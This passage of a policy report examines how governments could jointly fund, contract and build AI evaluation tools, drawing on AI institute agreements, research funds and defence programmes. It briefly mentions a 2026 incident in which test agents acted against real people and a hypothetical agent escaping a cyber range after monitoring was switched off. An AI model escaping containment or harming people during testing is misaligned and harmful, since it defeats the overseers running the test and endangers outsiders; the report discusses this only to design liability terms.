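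| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026 | Yes, including Five Eyes channels | Explore exchanges | Explore coordinated evaluations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The entries for the first US–UK memorandum, the two Singapore agreements and the UK–Australia memorandum are based on official summaries, and the signed texts may commit the governments to more. On the published evidence, no government has promised money for a joint evaluation tool or agreed to own one jointly. The agreements with Singapore and the one between Australia and Canada come closest, because they name the development of tools or testing frameworks as a subject.

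### Choosing a partner

The 2025 US–UK deal shows how a good technical partner can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to AI. The memorandum was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. In December, three months after the signing, the United States suspended work on the memorandum. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Britain had to make substantial progress in trade talks first, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated US officials.

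Work on the US-UK tech deal restarted slowly. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* described discussions in February 2026 about nuclear power and fusion. In April a British minister told Parliament that the two sides were still discussing the deal's governance and timelines, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). According to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026), the deal had been only partly revived by late October, and talks on digital taxes and online safety had stalled.

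The suspension need not have stopped the two AI institutes from working together, since the deal left existing agreements unchanged and the 2024 memorandum had no published link to trade. The Japanese deal had no trade condition either and took effect on signature. Governments that want to keep a shared tool running through a trade dispute should therefore cover it in a separate agreement between institutes. In June 2026 Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to the US deal (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). If that partnership included the same trade condition, it would share the US deal's main weakness, which is that a trade dispute could lead to its suspension.

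The best partner also depends on the tool. For the multilingual refusal test, Singapore looks well prepared. It has its own harness, has designed tests with South Korea, and has agreements with Britain and the EU that mention building tools or testing frameworks. For a cyber range, Britain, Canada and Australia have an advantage because all three belong to Five Eyes and each has an AI agreement with the other two. They would still need extra terms to share classified material, which the Australia–Canada memorandum does not authorise.

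Adding partners brings more skills but also more negotiation. If every pair of the Network's ten members signed its own agreement, there would be 45 agreements. A single agreement that members could join would be simpler, though the US government might not favour it. According to McKenzie, Kratsios told an audience in Japan that the United States rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and seeks bilateral agreements. As a practical compromise, two governments could write the first contract and let others sign the same terms later.

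### Clauses for a jointly built tool

The contract should begin by stating which tool the partners will build, what it must do, and who will deliver each part and when. It should also state what the project excludes, because otherwise a partner can reasonably expect access to related work that the other never meant to share. The scope can also be too broad. The 2025 US–UK deal covered so much, from AI to nuclear power, that a dispute over food rules could hold up all of it.

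An agreement needs separate ownership rules for code that a partner brings and code that the partners write together. Under the ITER agreement, members keep the inventions they had before the project and license those they create in it to one another, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. In an AI project, Britain could keep its rights in Inspect while both partners received full rights to new code built on it.

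An agreement that says only that the partners "jointly own" the new code leaves each partner's rights unclear, because national laws differ. Code that US federal employees write in their jobs has no copyright protection inside the United States, while the Crown owns the copyright in code that British officials write in theirs. When two parties share a copyright, US law generally lets either license the work without asking the other, but British law requires both to agree. Two institutes could therefore sign such an agreement and later disagree about whether one of them may give the code to a third country.

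Secondments can confuse ownership further. In the late 1980s, a Stanford University researcher went to the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a technique. He had already agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford, but he signed a visitor's form assigning related inventions to Cetus. Stanford later sued Roche, which had bought Cetus's rights, for infringing patents on an HIV test, and in 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled against the university. A secondment clause should settle who owns the visitor's work before the visitor signs anything else. It should also specify who employs and supervises the visitor, which systems the visitor may use and what the visitor may take home.

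A licence sets out what each partner may do with the tool, whoever owns it. At a minimum, both should be able to run it, read the source code, change it and hire contractors to maintain it, without a time limit. Britain contributed $2 billion to the F-35 but did not get all of these rights. In 2009 a US official on the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive the aircraft's software source code. A partner in that position can use the product but has to ask someone else for every important change. This would be particularly awkward for an AI institute, which may need to alter a harness within days of a new model's release.

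Governments may agree on how to build a test and still disagree about publishing the results. The Australia–Canada memorandum has the partners coordinate public announcements in advance, but it does not cover what happens if one wants to publish and the other objects. A medical dispute shows the danger of an unlimited veto. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared a company's thyroid drug with cheaper versions under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. They found that the drugs were equivalent, but withdrew their paper in 1995 after the company objected, and it was not published until 1997. An agreement on AI tests could give each partner 30 days to request the removal of hazardous details or classified information, after which either could publish the rest.

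Sharing with third countries needs its own clause, because ordinary confidentiality wording may be weaker than it looks. Under the Australia–Canada memorandum, a government that intends to pass on confidential information will seek to give its partner reasonable notice and tell the recipient that the material is confidential. The text does not require the partner's consent. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to World Health Organization laboratories after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Countries did not agree new rules on sharing such viruses until 2011. A country that supplies rare language data for an AI test could likewise stop sharing it if a company used the data in a product.

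The contract could list the governments that may receive the tool automatically and require written consent for everyone else. The partners would also have to check whether their other commitments could limit sharing. In November 2026, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UK were among the countries at the signing of a US-led declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The declaration is about supply chains, but the technology it describes includes software and knowledge, so a participant might cite it as a reason to refuse a transfer.

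The full texts of the Australia–Canada memorandum and the US deals with Britain and Japan contain no clause on liability. UK AISI's 2026 incident, in which agents acted against real people, shows why a joint cyber range would need one. The partners cannot sign away an outsider's right to claim, but they can agree in advance how to split the cost. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, for example, states that launch something together are each liable for the whole damage and may agree among themselves how to share the cost. Payment can be slow even under the convention. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite fell on Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

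Suppose two governments fund a range 60:40 and an escaped agent causes £1 million of damage. If a fault in the shared code allowed the escape, they could pay £600,000 and £400,000. If the institute running the test had switched off the monitoring, that institute's government could pay the full amount. The clause should also require immediate notice of an incident and let either partner halt testing. The payment terms must be in a binding contract, since a non-binding memorandum gives neither government a right to recover its share.

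The published agreements offer little guidance on resolving disputes. Australia and Canada agreed to resolve theirs by consultation, without courts or third parties. The 2025 US–UK deal has no dispute clause, and when the United States suspended it, the British government could only say that it hoped to resume work quickly. Partners in a software project could refer a technical disagreement to the two lead engineers, then to the institutes' directors, and finally to an outside expert chosen by both sides at the start, with a deadline at each stage. This process would keep an argument over a scoring rule from becoming a political dispute, though it would not settle a dispute that was already political.

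Exit terms determine whether the tool outlives the partnership. Either side can leave the Australia–Canada memorandum with six months' notice, after which the two consult on unfinished matters. The US deals with Britain and Japan set 180 days if the parties can't agree on a date. That may be too short to replace a harness that an institute uses every day, though it is reasonable for ending talks. Britain put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and lost its place in the secure part of the system when it left the EU. Keeping a copy of an AI tool's code protects a partner only if the partner also has a permanent licence to use it. Restricted test questions need different treatment, because the country that supplied them may want every copy deleted.

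## Paying for the work

Governments that build an evaluation tool together must decide whether their money can cross borders. A treasury usually prefers to pay its own country's researchers, but the best people for a job may work in the partner's country. The published AI agreements don't settle this, because none commits money to a shared tool. Experience in other fields suggests four arrangements.

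| Arrangement | Who holds the money | Who can receive it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | A central body | The best applicants in any participating country | Horizon Europe |
| Virtual common pot | Each government | Only applicants from the paying country | Eurostars |
| Standing binational fund | A foundation set up by both governments | Joint teams from the two countries | BIRD |
| Lead government with top-ups | The lead government, sometimes alongside its partners | Depends on each funder's terms | The Alignment Project |

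### Common pots

In a common pot, governments pay into one budget, and a joint panel funds the best proposals wherever the applicants live. According to *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, ERA-LEARN's guide for European research agencies, each government must let its money go to applicants in other countries and accept the panel's decisions, and a central unit must manage the budget and pay the grants.

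Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, is the largest example, with a budget of more than €90 billion. Countries outside the EU can join through an association agreement. An associated country pays a contribution based on the size of its economy, plus a fee, and its researchers then compete for grants on almost the same terms as those in the EU. The country gets no vote on the programme's decisions.

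The programme's founding regulation requires an automatic correction if the amount an associated country pays in and the grants its researchers win differ too much. Under terms that Britain negotiated in 2023, for example, the EU compensates Britain if its researchers win over 16% less than it pays in. This is a mild form of geographical return, a rule that a government's contribution must come back to its own country as grants or contracts. The European Space Agency applies a stricter version, dividing its contracts among member states roughly in proportion to what each pays. Many joint defence programmes divide work similarly.

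Several members of the Network could use Horizon Europe. The UK has been associated with almost all of it since 2024, while Canada and South Korea have joined the part that funds collaborative research on global challenges and industry. Kenyan organisations can receive grants without an association agreement because the EU funds applicants from many low- and middle-income countries. American organisations usually have to fund their own participation.

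But two institutes can use Horizon money to build a tool only if there is a call for proposals on a suitable subject and they win it. A call for work that affects EU security can be limited to applicants from the EU or named countries, which might exclude a partner from building a cyber range. A project that starts after 2027 will also depend on the next programme's rules.

The European Commission's interim evaluation in 2025 projected that each euro spent on Horizon Europe would add as much as €11 to the EU's economic output by 2045. That estimate comes from an economic model, and the Commission was assessing its own programme. The estimate also covers every kind of research, so it offers little guidance on whether a common pot would produce better evaluation tools than another arrangement.

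### Virtual common pots

In a virtual common pot, governments run one competition but keep their money separate. Experts rank all the proposals together, and each government pays only for its own country's winners.

Eureka, an intergovernmental network, runs its Eurostars programme for small firms this way. Eureka's *Eurostars call for projects* lists Canada, France, Singapore, South Korea and the UK among the countries funding the September 2025 call, and the EU adds money through Horizon Europe. The average project budget is €1.5 million, and Eureka sets no maximum.

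Under the 2026 rules, a project must have partners from at least two participating countries and be led by an innovative small or medium-sized firm, so an AI safety institute could take part but not lead. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site, innovative small and medium-sized firms must account for at least half of the project's cost, and no partner or country may account for more than 70% of the budget. The work must have a civilian purpose and take no more than 36 months. The United States, Japan and Australia are not funding countries, so partners from there would have to pay their own costs.

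According to Eureka, national funding bodies decide which organisations and activities they will support and at what rate, so two partners doing the same work may receive different amounts. Some countries also add their own paperwork, such as the separate national procedure that Bulgaria's National Innovation Fund opens after the international ranking. Even so, Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, expects applicants to hear the decision after about four months and to have contracts in less than seven.

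Innosuisse also describes the main drawback, which is that one country running out of money can block a highly ranked project. The national bodies work down the ranking and fund a project only if every country involved can still pay for its own participants. If a Canadian and Korean project ranks fifth but Korea's money runs out after the fourth, the project gets no funding, even if Canada has plenty left. A lower-ranked project from countries that still have money may be funded instead.

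The economists Paul Hünermund and Dirk Czarnitzki used this quirk to study whether Eurostars grants help firms grow. They compared firms that won grants with firms that didn't because a national budget had run out. On average, the grants had no measurable effect on sales or employment, but the results were better for projects that the judges had ranked higher. Passing over a strong project for a weaker one therefore reduces the benefit of the grants, at least when the aim is commercial growth.

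A mixed arrangement can reduce that cost. Governments keep most of the money for their own researchers and put the rest into a common pot, which helps fund strong projects from countries that have run out of money. Hünermund and Czarnitzki simulated this for Eurostars, where the EU supplied 25% of the money. They found that using the EU's share as a common pot would have avoided much of the virtual pot's extra cost, according to VoxEU's *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*.

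The governments have to agree in advance how to use the common money. If they divide it in proportion to what each pays, every country knows what it will get back, but strong projects may go unfunded. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* notes that using the money to fill funding gaps usually supports the most projects, though no country can then count on a fixed return.

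### Three governments and fifteen projects

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Governments A, B and C contribute £10 million, £4 million and £1 million to a competition. Each project costs £1 million and takes place in one country. Of the best fifteen proposals, seven are for projects in A, seven in B and one in C.

A common pot holds £15 million and funds all fifteen. A pays £10 million and B pays £4 million, but each one's researchers receive £7 million. C gets back what it pays.

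In a virtual pot, A funds its seven projects and has £3 million left over. B can afford only four of its seven, and C funds its one, so twelve of the best fifteen projects are funded. A could spend its remaining £3 million on lower-ranked projects at home, but three better ones in B would still go unfunded.

Now suppose the three governments share a pot but require that projects in each country receive at least 80% of what its government contributed. A must receive at least £8 million, B £3.2 million and C £0.8 million. A has only seven projects among the best fifteen, so the judges have to add an eighth from further down the list. That leaves £7 million. C's project takes £1 million and B gets the other £6 million, enough for six of its seven projects. The governments therefore fund fourteen of the best fifteen projects, plus one weaker project in A.

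A mixed arrangement can do as well or better. If each government puts 20% of its contribution into a common pot, the pot holds £3 million. A keeps £8 million, pays for its seven projects and has £1 million left unspent. B keeps £3.2 million and takes £2.8 million from the pot to pay for six projects. C keeps £0.8 million and takes the remaining £0.2 million to pay for its one project. The total is again fourteen projects. At 30%, the pot holds £4.5 million, exactly what B and C need to complete the list.

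| Rule | Funded in A | Funded in B | Funded in C | Total from the best fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pot | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Virtual common pot | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| At least 80% returned | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| 20% in common | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| 30% in common | 7 | 7 | 1 | 15 |

A's treasury might object to the common pot because it sends £3 million abroad. That objection is strongest when the main benefit is jobs and sales for local firms. With evaluation tools, A also benefits from work done in B if it receives a copy of the result and the right to use it. So the case for letting money cross borders is stronger here than in most industrial programmes, provided the agreement secures those rights.

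### A standing fund

The United States and Israel pay for joint industrial research through the Binational Industrial Research and Development Foundation (BIRD), a permanent foundation they created in 1977. They contributed equally to its endowment, which stands at $110 million. BIRD funds new projects from the income it earns by investing the endowment and from repayments on earlier projects. Each government appoints half of the board.

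An American and an Israeli company apply to BIRD together. BIRD pays up to half of the project's cost, to a maximum of $1.5 million, and takes no shares in the companies. They repay BIRD only if the product sells, at 5% of sales each year, until they have returned the grant, or up to 150% of it if repayment takes several years. For example, companies with a $1 million grant and sales of $4 million a year would repay $200,000 a year and reach the 150% ceiling of $1.5 million after seven and a half years.

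BIRD has supported more than 1,000 projects and credits them with over $10 billion in direct and indirect sales. Those figures show that the foundation has lasted and that some of its projects succeeded, but not how many of the products the companies would have developed without a grant.

Repayment from sales would bring in nothing for a free tool such as Inspect. The endowment is more relevant, because a tool needs upkeep for as long as institutes use it, and investment income does not depend on a new budget decision each year. But at a 4% return, spending £2 million a year would require £50 million upfront. That might make sense for a permanent joint engineering team, but hardly for a single test set that could be out of date in two years.

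### One government in the lead

One government can run the programme while the others contribute money, which avoids creating a new body. The lead government handles applications, reviews and most contracts. This saves its partners work but leaves them dependent on its staff and priorities.

Research councils have a related arrangement, the lead-agency agreement, in which they share reviewing but not money. Under Weave, an agreement among European research funders, researchers from two or three countries send one application to one country's agency. That agency reviews it in the usual way, and its partners normally accept the decision. Each agency then pays for the researchers in its own country. Applicants therefore don't have to win separate competitions for the same project.

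Institutes whose research councils already have such an agreement could use it to fund university work on a new test quickly. Government engineers who maintain a harness would probably need another source of money. There is little evidence on whether projects chosen this way produce better results, so the main argument for the arrangement is that it saves time.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the closest AI example of a fund led by one government, but it pays for alignment research, not evaluation tools. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them. Some of this work could also improve testing.

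UK AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first partners included the Canadian institute, two British research funding bodies, Amazon Web Services, the AI developer Anthropic and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and occasionally more.

Applicants began with a short proposal. UK AISI assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an expert who spent several weeks helping it improve its plan and budget. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full application. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. The process was a compromise between a single competition and separate choices by each government or private funder.

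Terms varied by funder. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that universities and non-profits typically received grants, while companies could receive investment in exchange for shares. Any limits on publishing results would depend on the funder and the project. Grants covered all eligible costs, but UK AISI normally paid them monthly after the work was done, so a small organisation would need enough cash to pay its staff in the meantime.

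UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in thirteen. The funded projects were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

By the time UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, the fund had reached £27 million. The largest contribution that any source specifies came from a company, OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined. Three governments now supported the project, but it was still a British programme with partners.

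A country can contribute to an international fund and still spend the money on its own projects, as Canada did. In July 2025 the Canadian government announced that its institute would contribute C$1 million (about £550,000 at the exchange rate implied by the announcement) through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity (Government of Canada, 2025). The money went to Canadian projects. CIFAR funded four of them through the Canadian institute's research programme, at C$165,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

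The first year's grants therefore total C$660,000. Extending all four for a second year at the same rate would bring that to C$1.32 million, more than Canada's original contribution. The Canadian money worked like a virtual common pot, in that Canada joined a much larger programme, with expert support and computing for its researchers, without sending its grants abroad. One of the four projects, on estimating very rare failures in language models, could also be useful to evaluators.

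In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer, but the partners did not get one. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely and gave no reason, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Some of the people who ran the fund had decided to leave. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit. Colleagues from the alignment team joined him at the non-profit, Resolution. No published statement links their departure to the missing round. Still, partners who want a programme to last should agree on several years of funding and on who will take over if the lead government stops.

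UK AISI's *Grants* describes another fund, which is more relevant to evaluation tools. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered researchers £50,000 to £200,000 for work that could include new evaluations. Foreign academics and non-profits could apply, but no other government shared the cost. Opening such a fund to contributions from other governments would be a modest change and could produce the first jointly funded test sets.

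### Money from AI developers

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon, which all develop or sell AI systems, helped to fund the Alignment Project. Such companies might favour research that is useful to their own products, or steer money away from work likely to embarrass them. Even if a company doesn't interfere directly, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid criticising it.

OpenAI partly answers this in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which says that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that experts had already vetted. The timetable makes this plausible. Applications closed in September 2025, and UK AISI had planned to make its decisions that November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February.

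That defence would be weaker in a later round, with the company as a partner from the start. Anthropic and Amazon were already partners when the first applications opened, and the rules let each funder apply its own scoring. UK AISI checked for conflicts of interest, and its final panel was independent of the research sponsors. But those sponsors were the experts who had helped applicants, so excluding them did not protect the panel from the companies that paid. The published rules don't specify whether a company could score a proposal that might expose faults in its own model.

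There are good reasons to accept some company money. It paid for research outside the companies, which Irving considers valuable because the companies' own safety teams tend to pursue a narrow range of ideas. Philanthropy may not be fully independent of the industry either. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a coming wave of donations to AI safety depends on two AI companies going public.

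The conflict would be more serious for evaluation tools. A company that helps pay for alignment research may gain useful ideas, but one that helps pay for a test of its own model also benefits if the test is easier or if it sees the questions early. Governments could accept company money for general software and pay for the test questions and scoring themselves. They should also publish each contribution, keep donors out of selection and make sure the project can survive if a donor leaves.

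A compulsory fee would give companies less influence than a voluntary gift, because they could not withdraw it after a bad result. US drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their own products since 1992. Critics still worry that regulators come to depend on the income, so a fee does not remove the conflict of interest. Charging one would also require legislation.

### Matching the money to the tool

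A mixed arrangement would suit the multilingual refusal test. Each government could pay its own speakers to write and check questions, which most treasuries would readily accept. The software that combines and scores the answers isn't part of any one country's share, so a virtual pot could leave it without a funder. If five governments each gave £400,000 and put 30% of it into a common pot, they would have £600,000 for the shared software and £280,000 each for work in their own languages.

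A cyber range is harder to divide because most of the cost goes to one system and the staff who secure it. One government could host the range while its partners pay fixed annual contributions for testing time. The partners should commit for at least three years, since the host would otherwise be hiring engineers with promised funding that could end at the next budget. They could also set aside a tenth of the money as a reserve to keep the range running for a few months if one of them withdrew.

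## Dividing the work and transferring the knowledge

Once governments have agreed how to pay for a tool, they have to decide who builds which part. That decision also largely determines what each partner learns, because people best understand the parts they have built. AI institutes have little experience of dividing work on a single tool, but defence ministries and large science projects have done it for decades, with mixed results.

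### Building from a partner's design

Under licensed production, the owner of a design lets another country manufacture it for a fee. Japan had built American military aircraft this way since the 1950s, but in the mid-1980s it wanted to develop its next fighter itself, while the United States wanted it to buy an existing American one. In November 1988 they compromised on the FS-X, later renamed the F-2, a heavily modified version of the American F-16. Japan would pay for the whole programme, and American companies would supply design data and receive 40% of the development work. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the FS-X was the first weapon the two countries developed jointly. A Japanese company still made much of its American engine under licence.

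Members of Congress feared that Japan would use the American data to build up a rival aircraft industry. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in February 1989, and contract talks deadlocked that August over the transfer and use of Japanese technology and what the Americans should pay for it. The US Air Force stopped delivering F-16 data until the governments settled in February 1990.

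Under the agreements, the United States would receive for free any technology that Japan had derived from American data, but would have to pay for technology that Japan had developed independently. The two sides then disagreed about which technologies belonged in each category. In 1993 Japan asked to reclassify 12 items as its own. The United States accepted four, and the other eight were still in dispute when GAO reported in 1997. Japan was reluctant to hand over the disputed items in the meantime.

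The US government would release the F-16's flight control software only if the American manufacturer, Lockheed, adapted it in the United States with minimal Japanese participation. Japan decided to write its own. By 1995, US officials told GAO they considered this software the only serious technical obstacle to the first flight, which was running about two years late. They couldn't judge its progress well, because no Americans were working on it.

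The estimated cost of development rose from 165 billion yen to 280 billion. Japan had planned to buy 130 aircraft but received only 94, the last in 2011, according to Aviation Week's *JSF-Buying Japan Balances Economics, Industrial Needs*. FlightGlobal's *Cancellation of Apache also on the cards as defence agency seeks cuts* reported that slow production had pushed the price of each aircraft to about $108 million, compared with an estimate of $80 million in 1996.

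The United States received about 40,000 technical documents, but its companies showed little interest in most of the Japanese technology. They thought the radar and the new composite wing would cost too much to make, though Lockheed reused some of the tooling methods. Experts told GAO that Japanese industry gained more lasting skills because it had done the difficult job of making all the aircraft's systems work together.

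Two institutes that extended an existing harness could repeat the FS-X dispute over what counts as derived. If Britain supplied Inspect and South Korea wrote a new scoring module for it, they could avoid that dispute by recording who owns each module when it enters the shared code, rather than classifying everything after it has become valuable.

In co-production, partners each make parts of a product to a shared design, which one of them may have created alone. For example, the Israeli company Rafael designed Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down short-range rockets. It entered service in 2011, and the United States began funding it that year with $205 million. Under a 2014 agreement, the American company Raytheon and its suppliers make some of the components. In November 2025, a joint venture between Raytheon and Rafael announced a $1.25 billion contract to make interceptors in Arkansas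 for Israel.

This has given Israel more interceptors and American factories more work, but it did not let the United States adapt the system freely. In 2019 the US Army bought two Iron Dome batteries for about $373 million. In March 2020 General John Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command, told Congress that the Army could not integrate them into its air defences. According to press reports, Israel had declined to release the source code. Like Britain with the F-35, the Army could use what it had bought but not change it. An institute that writes questions for a partner's closed harness would similarly be contributing to a tool it could not alter.

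### Equal partners and looser programmes

Britain, Italy and Japan are trying to avoid that inequality in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they launched in December 2022 to build a fighter by 2035. A treaty signed a year later set up a joint government agency to manage the programme. In 2025 BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and JAIEC of Japan formed Edgewing, an equally owned joint venture, to design the aircraft.

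Avoiding cost overruns is a good reason to have one agency and one main contractor. The European Commission's *Magnitude of the Cost Structure of Defence Research and Development Programmes* (2018), a study by outside researchers, found that overruns on joint programmes were particularly high when either was missing, citing the Eurofighter combat aircraft and the NH90 helicopter as examples.

It is too early to tell whether GCAP's structure will control costs. At a UK Parliament hearing a month after the treaty, an MP pointed out that the programme still had no cost estimate. The House of Commons Defence Committee warned in January 2025 that earlier multinational projects had suffered spiralling costs and accumulating delays, and that GCAP would have to do better to meet its deadline. A year later, Italy's defence ministry put the Italian share of development at €18.6 billion, about three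 times its 2021 estimate.

Equal ownership has not ended arguments about sharing knowledge either. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing its technology with Italy and Japan. The British government rejected the accusation. A joint agency can assign tasks, but the partner that knows most about a task still has to be willing to teach the others.

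AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, takes a looser approach in Pillar II, which is separate from its main project of providing Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers several technologies, including hypersonic weapons, AI, cyber and quantum, with no single product. The partners agree on projects one at a time, helped by an exemption from US export licensing. In November 2024, for example, they agreed to pool up to $252 million for as many as six hypersonic flight tests by 2028.

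Some of the AI work resembles what safety institutes might do. In a British trial in April 2023, the three countries put their AI systems on a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles, retrained models during flight and exchanged models. They later announced that their patrol aircraft would use common AI algorithms to process data from each other's sonar buoys. Each country could use the same software without agreeing to buy the same aircraft.

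A programme of this kind is easy to start, and one project can fail without ending the others. But its success is hard to measure without a product or a common deadline. Critics in all three countries have complained that Pillar II spreads its effort over too many technologies and has put little equipment into service. The Network's joint tests are similar in that members cooperate on exercises but do not owe each other a finished tool. If governments want a finished tool, they should give one project a named manager and a delivery date.

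### Contributions in kind

Partners in ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, make around nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, mainly as equipment, instead of in cash. The EU bears about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States about 9% each. Each partner orders its components from its own industry and receives a fixed credit for them, agreed in advance. If a component costs more than expected, the partner making it pays the difference.

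Treasuries like this arrangement because the money is spent at home, and each country's companies learn to make parts of a fusion reactor. To spread that experience, partners divided even closely related work. For example, Korea and Europe split the manufacture of the nine steel sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel, while Europe and Japan made the largest magnets from superconducting cable produced in six members' territories.

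The weakness of dividing the work this way shows when the parts are assembled. In 2022 ITER reported that the edges of vessel sectors already delivered did not match the design closely enough for automatic welding, and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes in the heat shields. Both problems needed long repairs. In July 2024 ITER's management proposed replacing the plan for a first test in 2025 with a schedule that would start research in 2034 and add about €5 billion in costs. The division of work was only part of the cause of the delay, since the pandemic and the difficulty of building a first-of-its-kind machine also contributed.

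Contributions in kind also make the total cost hard to know, because partners do not have to disclose what they spend at home. GAO noted that in the FS-X program, the United States had no right to see Japanese contractors' costs and might never learn the actual cost of development.

AI institutes could easily contribute in kind. One could supply computing time, another engineers and a third test questions. But a fixed credit for 500 questions would reward an institute for writing them quickly, even if half were ambiguous. The partners should give credit only for questions that another institute has checked.

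### The cost of each extra partner

Joint development usually costs more in total than development by one country, because partners have to negotiate requirements and run several management organisations. According to the Economics Observatory's *Global defence spending*, each partner in a combat aircraft project also wants a share of the advanced work on the airframe, engine and electronics, and the partners may duplicate flight test centres and assembly lines.

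According to a rule of thumb in defence economics, each new partner in a joint project raises the total cost but lowers the amount each one pays. If one country would pay 100 to develop something alone, the total for several partners is 100 multiplied by the square root of their number. Two partners pay about 141 in total, or 71 each, and three pay about 173, or 58 each.

The rule is based on experience, and no theory explains why the penalty should be exactly a square root. Economists usually quote it without tracing it to an original study. Some of the best public evidence for it comes from the UK National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), which found five joint projects for which officials had also estimated the cost of developing something comparable nationally.

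| Partners | Total under the rule | Each pays | Saving from adding the last partner | Joint estimates found by the National Audit Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 141 | 71 | 29 | 141 and 143 |
| 3 | 173 | 58 | 13 | 161 and 179 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 8 | 196 |

The match is close, but the figures are forecasts that officials made when they approved the projects. Nobody built the national alternatives, so their actual costs are unknown. Britain left one of the five projects, a frigate, in 1999, and later abandoned another, an armoured vehicle it was developing with the United States. Forecasters who already believed in the rule may also have used it to produce their figures, in which case the match would not be evidence for it.

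There is mixed evidence on whether cooperation causes overruns after a project is approved. The National Audit Office asked project managers why development on Britain's joint programmes had gone £1.3 billion over budget. They attributed about £145 million (11%) to cooperation, including £100 million from redefining the Eurofighter's requirements after Germany became concerned about its cost. This suggests that the original budgets had already allowed for much of the extra cost of working together. But the Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites a 1999 McKinsey review, which found that overruns and delays were both 30% greater on transnational projects than on comparable national ones.

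Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no evidence that more partners lengthen development. This counts against the common belief that projects become inefficient as soon as a third country joins, but it does not disprove the square-root rule, because they had limited data and measured time instead of money. The 2018 study for the European Commission also concluded that good management can keep the extra cost small.

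Cost estimators have proposed other formulas, and there are too few comparable projects to show which is best, so the square-root formula is useful only as a rough warning. It suggests that most of the saving comes from the first one or two partners, and that a government that expects to halve its bill by finding one partner will probably save less than that.

### What changes with software

Factories cause many of the disputes in defence projects. Producing more units lowers the cost of each, but partners lose some of that saving when they insist on separate production lines. Consultants working for the National Audit Office estimated that joint programmes achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones. Evaluation software costs almost nothing to copy, so governments that share it avoid disputes over factories.

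Development accounts for 25% to 30% of the cost of a combat aircraft programme, according to the 2018 study for the European Commission, but for nearly all the initial cost of an evaluation harness. If joint work makes development 41% more expensive, that alone adds about 10% to 12% to the cost of the aircraft programme and nearly 41% to the initial cost of the harness.

Suppose a harness would cost one institute £1 million. If four institutes each write their own, they spend £4 million in total. If they write one together and the square-root rule holds, they spend £2 million, or £500,000 each. If one institute writes it and all four split the cost, they spend £1 million, or £250,000 each. So the cheapest way to share software is usually for one team to write it and give everyone a copy.

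Nobody appears to have tested the square-root rule on evaluation tools, and the penalty may be smaller for software that its developers can correct quickly. Even so, governments should have a reason for joint development other than saving money, such as needing the tool to work in several languages or needing to understand it well enough to change it themselves. For evaluation tools, the valuable things to divide are access to the source code, the test contents and the time of skilled staff.

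### Splitting by component, risk area or language

Institutes can split the work by component, with one writing the harness, another the sandbox and a third the scoring software. Each can work at its own pace on something it does well. But the parts may not fit together, as with ITER's vessel. The two versions of the data-leak test by Singapore and South Korea, for example, handle the simulated user differently, so a scorer written for one might miss part of the conversation in the other and still produce a plausible score.

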